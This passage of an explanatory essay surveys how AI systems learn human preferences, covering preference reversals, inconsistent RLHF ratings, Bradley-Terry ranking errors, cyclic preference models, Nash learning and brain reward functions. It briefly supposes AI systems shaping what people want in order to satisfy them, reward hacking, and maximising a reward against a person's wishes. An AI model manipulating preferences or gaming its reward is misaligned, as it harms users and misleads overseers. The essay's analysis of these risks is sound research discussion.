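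A preference model that allows cycles wouldn't fix most of these reversals. In a 1990 experiment that Slovic co-authored, only 10 per cent of them involved circular preferences. The other 90 per cent came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing. For example, someone might price a bet at $6 and then take $5 in cash instead of playing it.

An AI investment adviser trained on such people's choices would favour safer bets, while one trained on the prices they put on bets would favour riskier ones. The learned reward would reflect how people were asked as well as what they want. Each reward model could still predict its own data well, so collecting more data in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem.

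Data collected for AI training show similar instability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but gave 0 to a differently worded version. These are extreme cases. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 71 per cent of pairs and by more than 30 in 17 per cent.

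Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts, because consistent raters tended to see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data. But part of the link between consistency and seeing harm could be an artefact, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would improve a reward model.

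Even the act of choosing can change what people prefer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and explain why. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the person's choice. People missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One person praised the rejected answer for its "specific and accurate information", although that answer wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The missed swaps don't show that the original choices were wrong, and some people's explanations still matched their original choice. But Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who were misled about which face they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices.

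If asking people what they prefer can change their preferences, talking to an AI system every day can too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people's stated preferences could succeed by shaping what they want.

### Stable values behind unstable answers

Unstable choices can come from stable values. In the experiments by Bavard and colleagues, people chose a symbol worth 7.5 cents more often than one worth 25 cents, because they had learned about the two alongside different alternatives. Presumably they wanted more money and made a mistake, but a program that assumed their choices reflected their values would infer that they valued the 7.5-cent symbol more.

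Some constructed preferences also fade. Simon (2008) reports that preferences shifted while people made a decision but returned to their earlier levels within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Slovic adds that experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eventually eliminated the reversals between choices and prices. The markets may have helped people express stable values they already had, or they may have taught people to be consistent without showing which of their original answers was right.

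Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings reflect real preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They also think it can be reasonable to treat someone who prefers A to B in 75 per cent of contexts as weakly preferring A.

However, stable values can be hard to recover from choices. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People can easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. With one of Xing's settings, they prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 88 per cent. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons overall and A only 60 per cent. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks B first, and collecting more votes would make this wrong ranking more certain instead of correcting it.

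Xing's model writes the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the true difference in value, β is how much attention the person pays to it, and η is a bias, such as a liking for longer answers. If people choose an answer 60 per cent of the time, ℓ is about 0.4. The answer could be better by 0.4 with β at 1, or better by 4 with β at 0.1. It could also be worse by 1, with β at 1 and a bias of 1.4 in its favour. The choices alone can't tell us which.

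Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. In the Boltzmann formula, reversing the signs of both β and $U$ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the same choices could come from a person who is trying to get what they like least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule this out.

### One scale with a better model of mistakes

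The most conservative response is to keep the single scale and improve the model of human error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of "resource rationality", in which people make good use of limited time and thought. A program using such a model would give more weight to a careful choice than to a hurried one. Assuming resource rationality narrows the possible explanations of behaviour more than a general preference for simplicity does, and it would make any explanation in which people seek what they dislike implausible.

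Better attention during data collection would also help. Xing shows that when attention (β) is low, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with 1/β². A tenfold drop in attention therefore requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. A few careful judgements can thus be more useful than many quick ones.

This approach works best when people would agree that they had made a mistake, as they probably would about the 7.5-cent symbol. It is less helpful with the two bets. Researchers say people "overprice" the riskier bet, but Slovic points out that using this word doesn't establish that the choice shows the true preference and the price is the error. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* suggests that knowing what causes reversals could help determine which ordering is relevant to a particular decision.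 If the ordering depends on the decision, a better model of error won't produce one scale for all decisions.

### Several values kept apart

A program could instead learn how people judge each option in different respects, and separately how they combine those judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates the options by each value, tries to combine these evaluations into one ordering, and then decides. The second stage can fail, for example when someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a richer country without political freedom cannot say which is better. The program could then record that the person was unable to rank the two, instead of assigning them a preference.

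This approach can describe the reversals between bets because it keeps the chance of winning separate from the size of the prize, and lets how much each one counts depend on how the question is asked. A single score for each bet would hide that dependence.

However, the program would have much more to learn. Someone's choices may reveal little about what they mean by "helpful" or "honest", so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using what language models have learned about such concepts from human writing. The program would still need a rule for acting when the values conflict, as would an agent with a vector reward.

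### Models that allow cycles

General preference models drop the requirement that each answer have its own score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version that gives each answer a vector and calculates a score for each pair. In the simplest case, each vector has two components, and the score for A over B is

$$s(A,B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score. If A, B and C are arrows of length 1, each turned 120 degrees from the last, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a score of 0.87. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of $u_A - u_B$ gives the winner of each pair a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, which reproduces the cycle that no scalar could fit.

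A model with a cycle has no best answer, so training needs a different aim. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the 70 per cent cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Any single answer would lose to one of the others in 70 per cent of comparisons, but the mixture wins half its comparisons with each of them.

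Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy treats groups of people more fairly than a scalar reward does. They imagine three groups, each with one strong preference, and together these preferences form a cycle. With a scalar reward, the AI system always gives one answer if one group is slightly smaller than the others, but switches entirely to another answer if that group becomes slightly larger. The Nash policy changes only slightly. With groups of about 32, 34 and 34 per cent, it gives the three answers with those probabilities.

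A mixture of answers is reasonable for restaurant recommendations but worrying for medical advice. If the preference cycle comes from people failing to notice a dangerous error, the Nash policy will sometimes give the dangerous answer. The policy also doesn't correct for the effect of asking people for prices instead of choices, because it learns to match whichever answers it gets.

Researchers have begun to train language models in this way. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play training may be unstable, proves that a modified method converges, and applies it to language models. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a general preference model in a method similar to GRPO and adjusts the weights on the model's dimensions during training to limit reward hacking. Xing's results suggest that any benefit from modeling cycles would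 be small on data like the Chatbot Arena votes.

A model can learn from cyclic preferences without a vector reward. Munos and colleagues have a language model compete against a mixture of its original and current versions, and reward it with the probability that people would prefer its answer to the mixture's. This reward is a single number, but it depends on both answers.

### Norms and reasons

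Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. People form preferences from reasons, and a ranking leaves those reasons out. Someone may prefer one film for its beauty and another for its humour, and a program given only the ranking would have difficulty predicting what that person would think of a third. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values on one scale. Elsewhere, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have agreed on.

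An investment adviser trained this way wouldn't have to decide whether a client's choice between two bets or the prices the client put on them showed the true preference. A good adviser would explain that the bets pay about the same on average and ask whether the client could afford to lose.

Developers would still have to find out which standards people accept, and people's answers may also depend on how they are asked. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* studies this effect in judgements about which treatment is more ethical. But people can read a written standard, object to it and revise it, which is much harder to do with a learned score.

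A scalar is probably good enough when one answer is clearly better, such as a correct proof compared with a wrong one. For decisions that involve several values, developers should ask people about their preferences in more than one way and, if the answers conflict, find out why before averaging them.

### Reading the brain's reward function

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, consider using neuroscience to infer the brain's own reward function. One possible method works backwards from dopamine. Rearranging the equation for the prediction error gives

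$$r = \delta + V(s) - \gamma V(s').$$

The rat at the water spout predicted 3 before the drink and 2 afterwards, and its prediction error was 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the calculated reward is 0.8 + 3 − 1.8 = 2, which is correct. But an experimenter would need to know the rat's predictions to calculate this. If the earlier prediction had been 2 instead of 3, the same error would imply a reward of 1. Dopamine neurons also differ from one another, and their signals depend on the animal's internal state.

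Another method would combine brain recordings with inverse reinforcement learning, because the recordings might rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. But so far, inverse reinforcement learning is limited to small problems and relies on doubtful assumptions about human rationality.

There may also be no fixed reward function for value learning to find. The brain's rewards vary with bodily needs, and Mineault and colleagues point out that they also change over a lifetime. Some depend on learning. For example, a young songbird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then fire more when its own singing sounds better than expected. If people acquire standards of music or conduct in a similar way, a list of inborn drives would leave out much of what they care about.

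Even a perfect reading of a person's reward function might not give value learning a good target. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin defines this function as the person's innate disposition to treat things as valuable when learning. Food, sex and some social contact are rewards in this sense, while people have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends. A life high in reward could still be good in many ways. It might require real friendships, and it could include knowledge and skill if making progress in learning is rewarding.

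But Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. If reward is an input to the part of the brain that makes decisions, direct brain stimulation could supply as much of it as anyone wanted, and many philosophers would not call a life spent that way good. People also seem to have several systems for learning values. If these systems use different reward functions, no single function is the person's own.

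What reinforces people can also differ from what they value. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes how an agent thinks and acts but doesn't necessarily become what the agent wants. Someone may grow to love a friend through many enjoyable evenings, yet refuse a drug that would provide the same reward without the friend. Mineault and colleagues mention the theory that obesity has spread partly because rich food stays rewarding after people have eaten enough. An AI system that tried to maximise that reward would keep bringing crisps to someone who wanted to stop eating them.

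According to Mineault and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wants to use the brain's reward function differently, by finding the innate drives behind human social and moral instincts, editing them and building them into AI systems. *Reward Function Design* suggests that these drives respond to what is going on in a person's mind as well as to outward behaviour, which would make them harder to copy. An AI system with such drives might care about people, but it would still have to learn from each person's words and actions what that person wanted.
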